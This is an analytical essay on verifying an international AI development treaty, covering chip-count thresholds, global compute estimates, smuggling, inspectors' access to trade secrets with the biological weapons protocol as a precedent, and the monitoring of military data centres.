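For 16 chips, Scher and colleagues get shorter times of 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Inspectors should probably plan around the shorter times, since a cheat would choose the fastest method.

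If the monitoring threshold were 1,000 chips, a cluster just below it could break the main limit in about a month. A threshold of 100 would give inspectors most of a year to find the cluster, and a threshold of 16 would give them two to five years. A lower threshold would be safer still, but the drafters already expect 16 to be difficult to enforce.

The 16-chip threshold is also meant to spare hobbyists, few of whom own that many. It would probably still cover many universities and ordinary companies, because three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to cross it.

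Splitting a cluster up is the obvious way around the rule. Sixty-three rooms with 16 chips each hold about as much computing power as the thousand-chip cluster, although slow connections between the rooms would waste some of it. The draft forbids networking small groups of chips like this. But none of the rooms would have to be registered, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants to find them.

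As algorithms improve, the monitoring threshold would have to fall every year to keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more capable than they are today. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. The drafters mention that it might have to drop to eight, but that would offset less than eight months of progress.

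A fixed threshold therefore cannot last for decades unless the ban on research works extremely well. A single cut from 16 to 8 would be enough for ten years only if algorithmic gains slowed to about 7 percent a year.

### How many chips would governments have to count?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that a little over 60 giant sites represented about 12 million in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, which implies a total of about 44 million. That total is rough because some of those sites were still under construction, but it fits the growth rate. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022,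 which would turn 20 million into about 40 million by July.

About 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is larger by number of chips, about 18 percent, but 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that it relies more on weaker chips. The same article puts the American share of new computing power at 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

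Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

If governments accounted for 99 percent of a stock of 44 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 440,000. That is more than OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates at about 386,000. Running together at 40 percent utilization, the missing chips could exceed the MIRI agreement's main training limit in about an hour and a half.

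Whether a 1 percent gap is tolerable depends on the rest of the treaty. Plan A relies on legal projects to outcompete a secret one. Under the MIRI agreement, nobody else may train at scale, so a secret project with 1 percent of the chips could become the most advanced in the world. About 80 chips working together could reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, and no government could count 44 million chips to within 80. The MIRI agreement therefore also needs its research ban, informants and intelligence agencies to stop secret training on uncounted chips.

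Public estimates of AI chip numbers are far from accurate to within 1 percent. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end, and the database leaves out smaller manufacturers. Governments could get much more accurate counts if they had the power to demand company records, though nobody has tried this at such a scale.

### Owners, costs and remote access

Governments could find and monitor most AI computing power, even though many people own AI chips. Washington could reach most of America's capacity by dealing with five companies, and four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

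But a few owners can have many buildings. Scher and colleagues, relying on data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), write that the vast majority of chips sit in relatively few facilities. Yet if the 60-odd giant sites hold only 27 percent of the total, about 32 million H100-equivalents are elsewhere. At an average of 10,000 per site, they would fill another 3,200 sites. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, so chip inspectors might need an organisation several times larger than the IAEA, and they would need it quickly.

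Moving the small clusters could also take longer than the treaty allows, because the chips would need data centre space with enough power. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so rehousing a million H100s, about 2 percent of the world's stock, would take about 1.4 gigawatts of spare capacity. That is almost three-quarters of the power OpenAI's whole fleet used at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that governments may have to build more space first. Leaving medium-sized clusters where they are would reduce the problem but mean more sites to inspect.

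Moving the chips would change less for their owners than it might seem. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so a university that had to use its chips remotely would be working the way they already do. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent.

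This reply is weaker for organisations that bought chips to avoid the cloud. Epoch AI notes that some companies want to keep control of their systems or protect private data. They would lose part of what they paid for even if the government compensated them. A treaty could let them lock their own servers inside the monitored building and, as Scher and colleagues suggest, offer them cheap electricity as an inducement. These owners could object loudly, but they hold too little of the world's computing to make consolidation infeasible.

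### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling is a better objection, because it has already put a large number of chips outside the normal records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the latest figure, which is higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the computing per watt of OpenAI's 2025 fleet.

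Outsiders' ability to estimate this at all supports the defenders. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so even a smuggled chip usually starts with a legal export. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese figures, with China reporting 75 times as much server value as Taiwan. Part of this gap is harmless, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers.

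Trade records can show roughly how many chips are missing but not which buildings they are in. To locate them, American inspectors would need Chinese companies to declare them, and a company that declared smuggled chips would be giving Washington evidence of a crime. The treaty would probably have to include an amnesty, though that might annoy Congress. Without one, companies would leave smuggled chips out of their declarations, and those are the chips that worry Americans most.

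The supply-chain argument also depends on Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory and would not accept as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. This approach seems workable, since China has tolerated the nuclear version for decades.

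Chinese-made chips are harder to trace from outside China. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, and the sales records are in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because much of the infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* can only express the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

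Chinese production is concentrated too, which would help once inspectors had access. Under the MIRI agreement, they would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop production. Beijing would have to open Huawei's supply chain as well as its data centres, which would ask a lot of the industry it is building to escape American pressure. Inspectors would still have to rely on China's own account of much of what Huawei made before they arrived.

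### Who has more to hide?

Americans usually worry about a secret Chinese project, but Beijing has at least as much reason to worry about a secret American one. If the United States has 72 percent of a stock of 44 million H100-equivalents, a 1 percent gap in its accounts is about 320,000 H100-equivalents. The same gap in China's accounts is 44,000. China would have to hide about 7 percent of its chips to match a 1 percent American gap, so allowing both countries the same percentage error would not make them equally secure. A fair treaty might instead allow each country the same number of missing chips, which would require Washington to keep much more accurate accounts than Beijing.

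Chips are easiest to hide before the treaty begins, and negotiations could give a government years to stockpile them. Chips stored in a warehouse use no electricity and give off no heat, so satellites are little help in finding them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies start counting chips before the agreement takes effect, and that inspectors go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Hidden chips become easier to detect when someone runs many of them in one place, since 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts.

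A hidden stockpile might also matter less over time, depending on how many new chips the treaty allows. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year under monitoring, 440,000 hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 1 percent of the total to 0.3 percent within a year. This dilution helps Plan A, but the MIRI agreement could limit the production of new chips, in which case a hidden stockpile would stay large compared with the rest of the world's stock until the chips wore out.

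Concentrated supply limits how much either side can hide. Neither government can secretly build a chip industry like Taiwan's, and most of the computing power in use today comes from chips that are only a few years old, so their records should still exist. That is probably enough to rule out a hidden rival to the biggest companies, but not a secret project with tens of thousands of chips. A suspicious government would know this when deciding whether to sign.

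### Would the register become a target list?

A rival could use a register of every large cluster to choose targets for an attack. Scher and colleagues want this to some extent. They write that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that a credible threat to disable them would discourage a state from racing for superintelligence. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website uses the blunter word "destroy".

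The register would reveal little about the biggest sites that satellites have not already shown. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to map a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, and estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a small research group can do this, the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army presumably can too. The register would put smaller clusters in new danger, because they would lose the protection of being scattered and obscure.

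Remote access and concentrated supply make consolidation practical, but they do little to answer the objection that it would leave chips exposed to attack. Remote access would let owners keep using their chips after a move, but it would not protect the chips from a missile. Concentrated supply would make an attack harder to recover from, because a country that lost its main data centres would have to wait for replacements from the same few factories. The better reply is that both countries already depend on huge, visible data centres that the other could hit.

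Plan A would deliberately make new data centres vulnerable by putting China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, each next door to the rival. This is technically possible because engineers in Beijing could use a data centre in Alberta remotely, much as companies use distant cloud servers today.

This arrangement would be politically difficult. China would have to trust its most valuable computers to Canada, a close American ally whose police arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at Washington's request. The United States would depend on Mongolia, which is landlocked between China and Russia, so every shipment of chips would have to cross the territory or airspace of one or the other. Each government would also have to believe that its rival would not interfere with the machines while the deal lasted, even during a crisis over Taiwan.

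The exposure would be small at first, because existing data centres would stay in their home countries. But if the world's stock of AI computing grew 3.3-fold in a year and all the growth went to the new sites, those sites would hold about 70 percent of the stock by the end of that year. At that rate, a government that regretted the arrangement would have little time to change its mind.

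## Can inspectors enter a data centre without taking company secrets?

Once governments have found the chips, inspectors have to check what the chips are doing. An inspector who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model can probably also learn something about how the company trains its models, which competitors would pay a great deal to know. How much inspectors learn depends mainly on which rule they are enforcing. They can count chips without learning many company secrets, but to enforce a ban on research they would have to read the research.

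### What would each level of access reveal?

The table is ordered from outside the building inwards. A model's weights are its parameter values after training, so anyone who has them can run the model.

| Access | What an inspector could learn | Treaty rule that needs it | Harm if a rival learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Floor space, cooling and electricity use, and so a rough figure for total computing | Finding undeclared sites | Small, since satellites show most of it |
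| Chip counts | Number, type and serial numbers of the chips | Chip consolidation | Modest: suppliers and expansion plans |
| Network layout | How fast the chips exchange data, and so whether the site could train a large model | A ban on training at sites meant for inference | Moderate: the design of the cluster |
| Workload records | Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | A FLOP limit | Considerable: the size and timing of the next model |
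| Code | The training methods | A research ban or a list of permitted techniques | Severe |
| Model weights | The model itself | Rerunning a training job to check it; some capability tests | Severe: a copy of the product |
| Customer data | Prompts, documents and rented jobs | Limits on how people use existing models | Severe, mostly for the customers |

If companies were honest, workload records would be enough to enforce a FLOP limit. For example, if a log shows 20,000 H100s running one job for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, an inspector can calculate that the job used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the MIRI agreement's main limit. The inspector doesn't need to see any code to do this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a check that reveals even less. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a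 late reply suggests that the chip is busy but doesn't reveal what it is doing.

A cheat would falsify the log, for instance by recording a training run as customer inference, so Scher and colleagues list further checks. Inspectors could measure network traffic, because training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. They could also rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. But to rerun a training job, someone needs its code, data and starting weights. Inspectors who distrust the log therefore need the more intrusive access further down the table, even when the rule concerns only quantities. It would help a lot if jobs could be rerun on sealed machines that reveal only whether the results match, as engineers hope, but such machines aren't ready.

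Inspectors would have to test a model's abilities to check that it stays under Plan A's capability ceiling, but they could do this through the company's own systems without taking a copy of the model.

### Why would companies and their governments object?

The most valuable secrets are often methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but a company that found a comparable method today would have every reason to keep it secret. For a Chinese laboratory short of chips, learning such a method would help about as much as having seven times the training hardware.

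Methods are also the hardest secrets to protect from a visitor. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte or two, so guards can at least search inspectors for a drive. But the idea behind the transformer fits in a few pages, and an inspector who understood it could remember it after leaving.

Cloud companies also hold their customers' secrets. An inspector in one large data centre might come across the work of an AI company, a hospital and a bank, and the owner may have promised all three confidentiality.

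Governments worry that a rival would send spies as inspectors. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argued that, in biotechnology, foreign inspectors with the right training would recognise commercial secrets immediately. AI inspectors would also need expertise to do their job, and people who can judge whether a training run is legal can usually also make use of what they see.

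This year's dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, shows how strongly Washington feels about such losses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and describes this as systematic industrial espionage. The White House science office has published a memo on the practice, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue and wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Still, if members of Congress regard harvesting a chatbot's answers as theft, they are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors who can read its code.

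Distillation also complicates Plan A's capability tests. An inspector who can ask an unreleased model unlimited questions could train a copy on the answers, so the rules would have to limit the number of questions.

However, the companies' position could change. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Their endorsement commits them to very little, but a company opposed to all foreign inspection would have had good reason to withhold it.

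### The biological weapons protocol

The United States faced a similar choice over biology, and it refused. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons after joining. In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate an additional binding agreement, called a protocol, to promote compliance. The talks began in January 1995 and lasted six and a half years.

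Biological facilities are hard to inspect because most of their equipment also has peaceful uses. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, notes that a weapons maker needs essentially the same equipment as a producer of vaccines, beer or yogurt. A 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal in weeks.

By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a compromise text. It would have required each state to declare the facilities most useful to a would-be weapons maker, but exempted many biodefence sites and most drug factories. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites at random, and made further visits to clear up doubts about the declarations. A state that suspected a violation at a facility could have requested an investigation there, which would have gone ahead if a simple majority of an executive council agreed.

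The protocol contained many protections for secrets. Inspectors could not take samples during ordinary visits, and the host decided where they could go. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther add in *A Tough Call* that the host could remove from the final report anything it considered irrelevant. They supported the protocol, but only narrowly, because they thought hosts that fully used these protections could make the visits much less revealing.

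The American drug industry wanted still less inspection. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), accepted declarations and investigations of suspicious sites but opposed visits to sites that nobody suspected. PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists explained their positions in a joint article in August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. In it, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues write that industry thought the value of such visits did not justify the risk to trade secrets and to a plant's reputation. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of bacteria, and Congress had recognised in 1999 that one strain could represent a large part of a company's investment.

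Industry groups also argued that the visits would catch nobody. Inspectors would announce them well in advance, and industry officials said a cheat could quickly remove the evidence by flushing the equipment with bleach, as Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld. An earlier visit may have hardened their views. Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994 under a separate agreement, and the State Department handled the visit so poorly that companies became warier of foreign inspectors.

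According to Tucker, the US Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect biodefence and other military work, while the National Security Council staff wanted more intrusive ones. Because of the deadlock, the American delegation played little part for the first three years. In January 1998 the Clinton administration settled on a compromise that would let a challenge inspection proceed if a simple majority of the governing body approved, whereas PhRMA wanted to require three-quarters.

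On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol even with changes. His main argument, published in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats. He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. But a plant's capacity would reveal the size of its market to inspectors, and the arrangement of its equipment might reveal why it was efficient. Mahley also objected that the protocol would endanger American biodefence work and that some countries were using the talks to attack export controls.

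The talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country there that did not support the protocol. The protocol might have failed anyway, since China, Iran, Pakistan and others had serious objections to the text and may have been content to let the United States take the blame.

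### How much did trade secrets matter?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) overstates the role of trade secrets when it says that the United States rejected the proposed verification because of concerns about proprietary information. Mahley said that no modification would make the inspections work, so perfect protection for drug companies' secrets would not have changed the decision.

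Other evidence suggests that the protections were adequate. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, reports that Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had shown how to protect confidential information, and that he was confident of doing the same for biology. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks and concluded from every one that inspectors could do useful work without exposing secrets. The United States reported none. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol and thought American officials were using industry as an excuse, but Mahley's own testimony is hard to reconcile with the speech he gave ten months later.

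The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed that the United States had built a model of a biological bomb and a plant for producing biological agents, and planned to make a new strain of anthrax. Brugger notes in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the convention permits defensive work, but the Pentagon and the CIA still had good reasons not to want inspectors at their sites.

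Concern about trade secrets did more damage indirectly. American negotiators, partly on industry's behalf, pressed for fewer declarations, no sampling and more control for the host. This weakened the inspections, which Washington then rejected as too weak. The same could easily happen to an AI treaty, because each concession to companies would give sceptical senators another reason to call the inspections useless.

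Not everyone in the industry thought that secrecy and inspection were incompatible. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections (CSIS 2004), but by then there was no protocol to test.

### Why did chemical companies let inspectors in?

The United States had accepted tougher inspections of chemical plants in 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes routine visits and sampling, neither of which is in the biological text, and allows challenge inspections almost anywhere. So the drug industry was resisting a milder scheme than chemical companies already had. Rosenberg points out that the chemical treaty also covers most pharmaceutical plants, because they make drugs by chemical processes.

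Chemical companies accepted this partly because they had helped write the rules for managed access. Under these rules, as Klotz and colleagues describe them, the inspectors and the host first negotiate which places the inspectors will see and what they will do there. The host may protect anything confidential, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. Staff can cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a banned chemical, so that the inspectors don't learn the formula of a commercial product.

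Mahley gave another explanation in his speech. Companies make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors could visit every such plant regularly, and an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. But nobody could list every laboratory capable of growing bacteria. Mahley was still making this sort of argument in 2010, when, according to Dando and Whitby (2025), he named the chemical treaty's popularity as a model for biology among Washington's concerns.

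Trade probably mattered as well. The chemical treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American companies would have lost exports if the Senate had rejected it. Drug companies had no comparable reason to want the biological protocol.

For inspection purposes, data centres are more like chemical plants than biology laboratories. They are large, expensive and easy to recognise, and even if there are several thousand of them, inspectors could visit them all. An inspector can count chips while a screen hides the cabling, much as a chemist can test a sample for only one banned substance. Managed access should therefore work well for chip consolidation and fairly well for a FLOP limit.

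Company secrets are hard to protect when inspectors are enforcing a research ban. If the treaty prohibits better training methods, an inspector has to look at a company's training methods to see whether they are better. Research is also much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which closely resembles Mahley's description of biology.

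### Would confidentiality rules be enough?

The MIRI agreement requires its agency to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, a duty modelled on the IAEA's. Inspectors may review training code and data at the company's site, but may not take storage devices away. After a challenge inspection, they may pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

However, another clause requires the agency to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. The confidentiality rules would therefore do little to keep an American company's secrets from the Chinese government, though they would protect them from Brazil, journalists and perhaps domestic competitors.

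If OpenAI used more than 10^22 FLOP to update one of its current models, the agency could ask for the weights. Read literally, the no-filtering clause would then require the agency to give them to China. The drafters surely did not intend this, and a company could avoid it by keeping its updates small, but American lawyers would quickly notice the problem.

The list of permitted techniques creates a similar problem. A company may use only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so it must either submit a secret method for approval, which reveals it to both governments, or stop using it in large runs. Secret methods would be worth less while the treaty lasted, because nobody could use them to build a frontier model. If the treaty collapsed, they would regain their value, but China would also have any that companies had submitted.

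Drafters could have the agency share only its findings, such as "this run used 4 × 10^23 FLOP and permitted methods", and keep code and weights out of the files. But Scher and colleagues included the no-filtering clause because they expect both powers to insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis. If a government refuses to rely on the agency's findings, it cannot also expect the agency to keep secrets from the other side.

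Criminal penalties would not deter the inspectors who worry companies most, those who would pass secrets to their own governments. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face such penalties for leaks. But under the MIRI agreement, inspectors representing the United States and China must approve each large training run in person, and China would be very unlikely to prosecute one of its own officials for telling it about an American algorithm.

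The joint article by Klotz and colleagues suggests some more practical safeguards. Companies could comment on proposed inspectors before the government accepted them, and the manager of a private site, who knows best what is secret, would decide on access. The first idea would transfer easily to AI, but the second would be risky in a country where the government might be helping the company to cheat.

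### Have the secrets leaked already?

A more cynical reply is that rival states can already steal these secrets, so inspectors would do companies little extra harm. AI Frontiers uses this argument to defend whole-lab inspection, which would open companies' internal records to foreign inspectors. Employees move between companies and post breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Spies can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery.

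AI companies' security was poor in 2024. Belfield reports that none had reached level 3 that year on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and protection against the most capable states requires level 5.

But a state that could steal secrets has not necessarily done so. The distillation dispute suggests that Chinese laboratories do not have the weights of the best American models, because a laboratory that had them would not need thousands of fake accounts to imitate those models. Chinese intelligence either does not have the weights or has not shared them with the laboratories. What spies obtain may also be incomplete or out of date, while an inspector could read everything and ask the engineers to explain the difficult parts.

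The reply is even weaker for companies than for states. An intelligence agency may keep a stolen method to itself, because handing it to a commercial laboratory could expose the source. OpenAI would lose little money if a Chinese agency did this with one of its methods, but it would lose a great deal if the method reached Google, which could happen if an American inspector later took a job there. Chinese companies have similar worries. Anthropic reports that they seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly, which gives them more to hide than they had two years ago.

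The better a company's security, the more a rival would gain from inspection. At level 5, inspectors would be giving the rival secrets that its spies could no longer obtain. According to AI Frontiers, protecting AI development from states will remain enormously difficult. If so, for some years inspection may reveal little that spies couldn't steal anyway. But the events most likely to persuade governments to sign, such as a serious accident or a sudden jump in capability, would also persuade companies to tighten security. Inspectors would then be a security risk, since a third country that stole one inspector's login could read whatever the inspector could.

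If China can already steal American algorithms, Washington's offer of access to them is also a weaker reason for China to accept American inspectors.

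## What would happen to military computing?

Inspecting military sites is riskier than inspecting companies, because leaked secrets could help an enemy defeat an army rather than just cost a company money. Governments therefore usually try to keep outsiders away from military sites, and they could ask for an AI treaty to exempt them. But AI chips work just as well on an army base as anywhere else, so a government could train a forbidden model in a military or intelligence data centre if those were exempt. Including them in the treaty would give defence ministries a strong reason to oppose it.

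*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes a related problem in which states may want to limit competition over a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. Friedman writes that a shared fear of AI leaves some questions unsettled, including who inspects military-linked infrastructure.

### How closely do armed forces depend on commercial AI?

The Pentagon buys much of its computing from the companies a treaty would regulate. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their models. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

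The Pentagon does some of its computing on ordinary commercial infrastructure and some in isolated data centres. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing for the American government, including its secret and top-secret cloud regions. That much power could run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. Civilian agencies will use some of this capacity, but if the treaty exempted a tenth of it as military, those 120,000 H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI agreement's main training limit in about six hours.

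China reveals less about its military computing, but its armed forces also use commercial models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a self-driving military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's models. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages private companies to share technology with the armed forces, and its intelligence law requires them to help the security services when asked. American inspectors would therefore find it hard to rule out military work at any large Chinese data centre.

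Neither military is likely to welcome outside control. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon mainly objected to a private supplier setting the terms, so it might be more willing to accept limits the president had negotiated. But a treaty would also give a rival government a say in those limits.

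### What do the blueprints provide?

The MIRI agreement has no military exemption. Its chip rules cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, whoever owns it, and its training limits apply to governments as well as companies. The table shows what some of its clauses would mean for armed forces.

| Duty in the MIRI agreement | Effect on armed forces |
|---|---|
| Update a register of chips and their locations every 90 days | Each rival would have an inventory of the other's military clusters |
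| Give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval | An army would need permission to move three eight-chip servers to another base, except in an emergency |
| Get approval from American and Chinese inspectors for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A Chinese official could block the training of a Pentagon model |
| Switch off chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about their use | A military site that kept its work secret might have to shut down |
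| Protect people who report violations to the international agency or another party | The United States could not prosecute an officer who, in good faith, told Beijing about hidden chips |

Article VII softens this a little by allowing verification methods to vary with a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but that someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work happens there. They also worry that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

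These concessions change how inspectors check military sites but don't exempt the sites from checks. The rules on challenge inspections come closer to exempting the United States and China, because these inspections need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. As long as both countries sit on the council, either could veto an inspection of its own bases. But a veto would look suspicious, and it could be dangerous, because Article XII permits sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, against a state when credible evidence shows it is trying to build superintelligence.

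Plan A's treatment of military sites is less clear. According to Astral Codex Ten, "all new and existing chips" would go to secure data centres that both countries audit, which seems to include the armed forces' chips. But Alexander does not explain what would happen if a government declared a data centre but barred foreigners from it because it was military. He discusses military AI mainly as a form of cheating, in which China hides 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military system it can.

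An exempt military data centre would give a government the same opportunity, and the government wouldn't have to hide it. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare, but a declaration doesn't help much if nobody is allowed to check how the chips are used. Amazon plans to build 1.2 million H100-equivalents of computing power for the American government. That is 2.7 percent of the current world stock of 44 million, although the stock will be much larger by the time Amazon finishes building.

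The 2023 compute-cap treaty and *A Narrow Path* mostly postpone the problem. A defence ministry could find either easier to accept at first, because foreign inspectors would not arrive immediately.

### When does monitoring become too dangerous to accept?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal to limit arms must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal (the security requirement). The two conflict when the inspections needed to catch cheating also expose weaknesses that an enemy could use.

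Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If we ignore the lower value of future benefits, the first state will comply when:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus created by the deal, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose. It includes p because, in the model, everyone finds out when a programme succeeds.

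For example, suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the chance of detection must be at least 33 percent. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the chance of detection must be at least 88 percent. So the faster a state can cheat, the more intrusive the monitoring must be.

The security requirement limits how much monitoring a state can accept. If it could safely allow inspections with at most a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, a deal would be possible only if that chance were enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman predict that states will not reach a deal when spies and satellites cannot provide enough assurance and the inspections that could provide it would expose too much. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to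 cheat.

They cite several historical cases in support, including Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. His fear that inspections would help it do so was reasonable, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons to hide.

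Britain had a different reason to resist inspections between the world wars. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it didn't want other countries to find out. A military that is behind in AI could have the same worry. Chinese generals might refuse inspectors because they have fewer chips than the Pentagon thinks, and the Pentagon would probably take the refusal as a sign that they had more.

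Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s in ten equal halls. A company serves ordinary customers from nine of them, and an air force uses the tenth to plan its supply flights. All ten halls together could exceed the MIRI agreement's main limit in about seven hours, and the military hall alone could do so in about three days. Analysts can use satellites to observe the building and estimate its power use, but not to determine reliably whether the chips are training a model or running one. The treaty would therefore need some monitoring inside the building.

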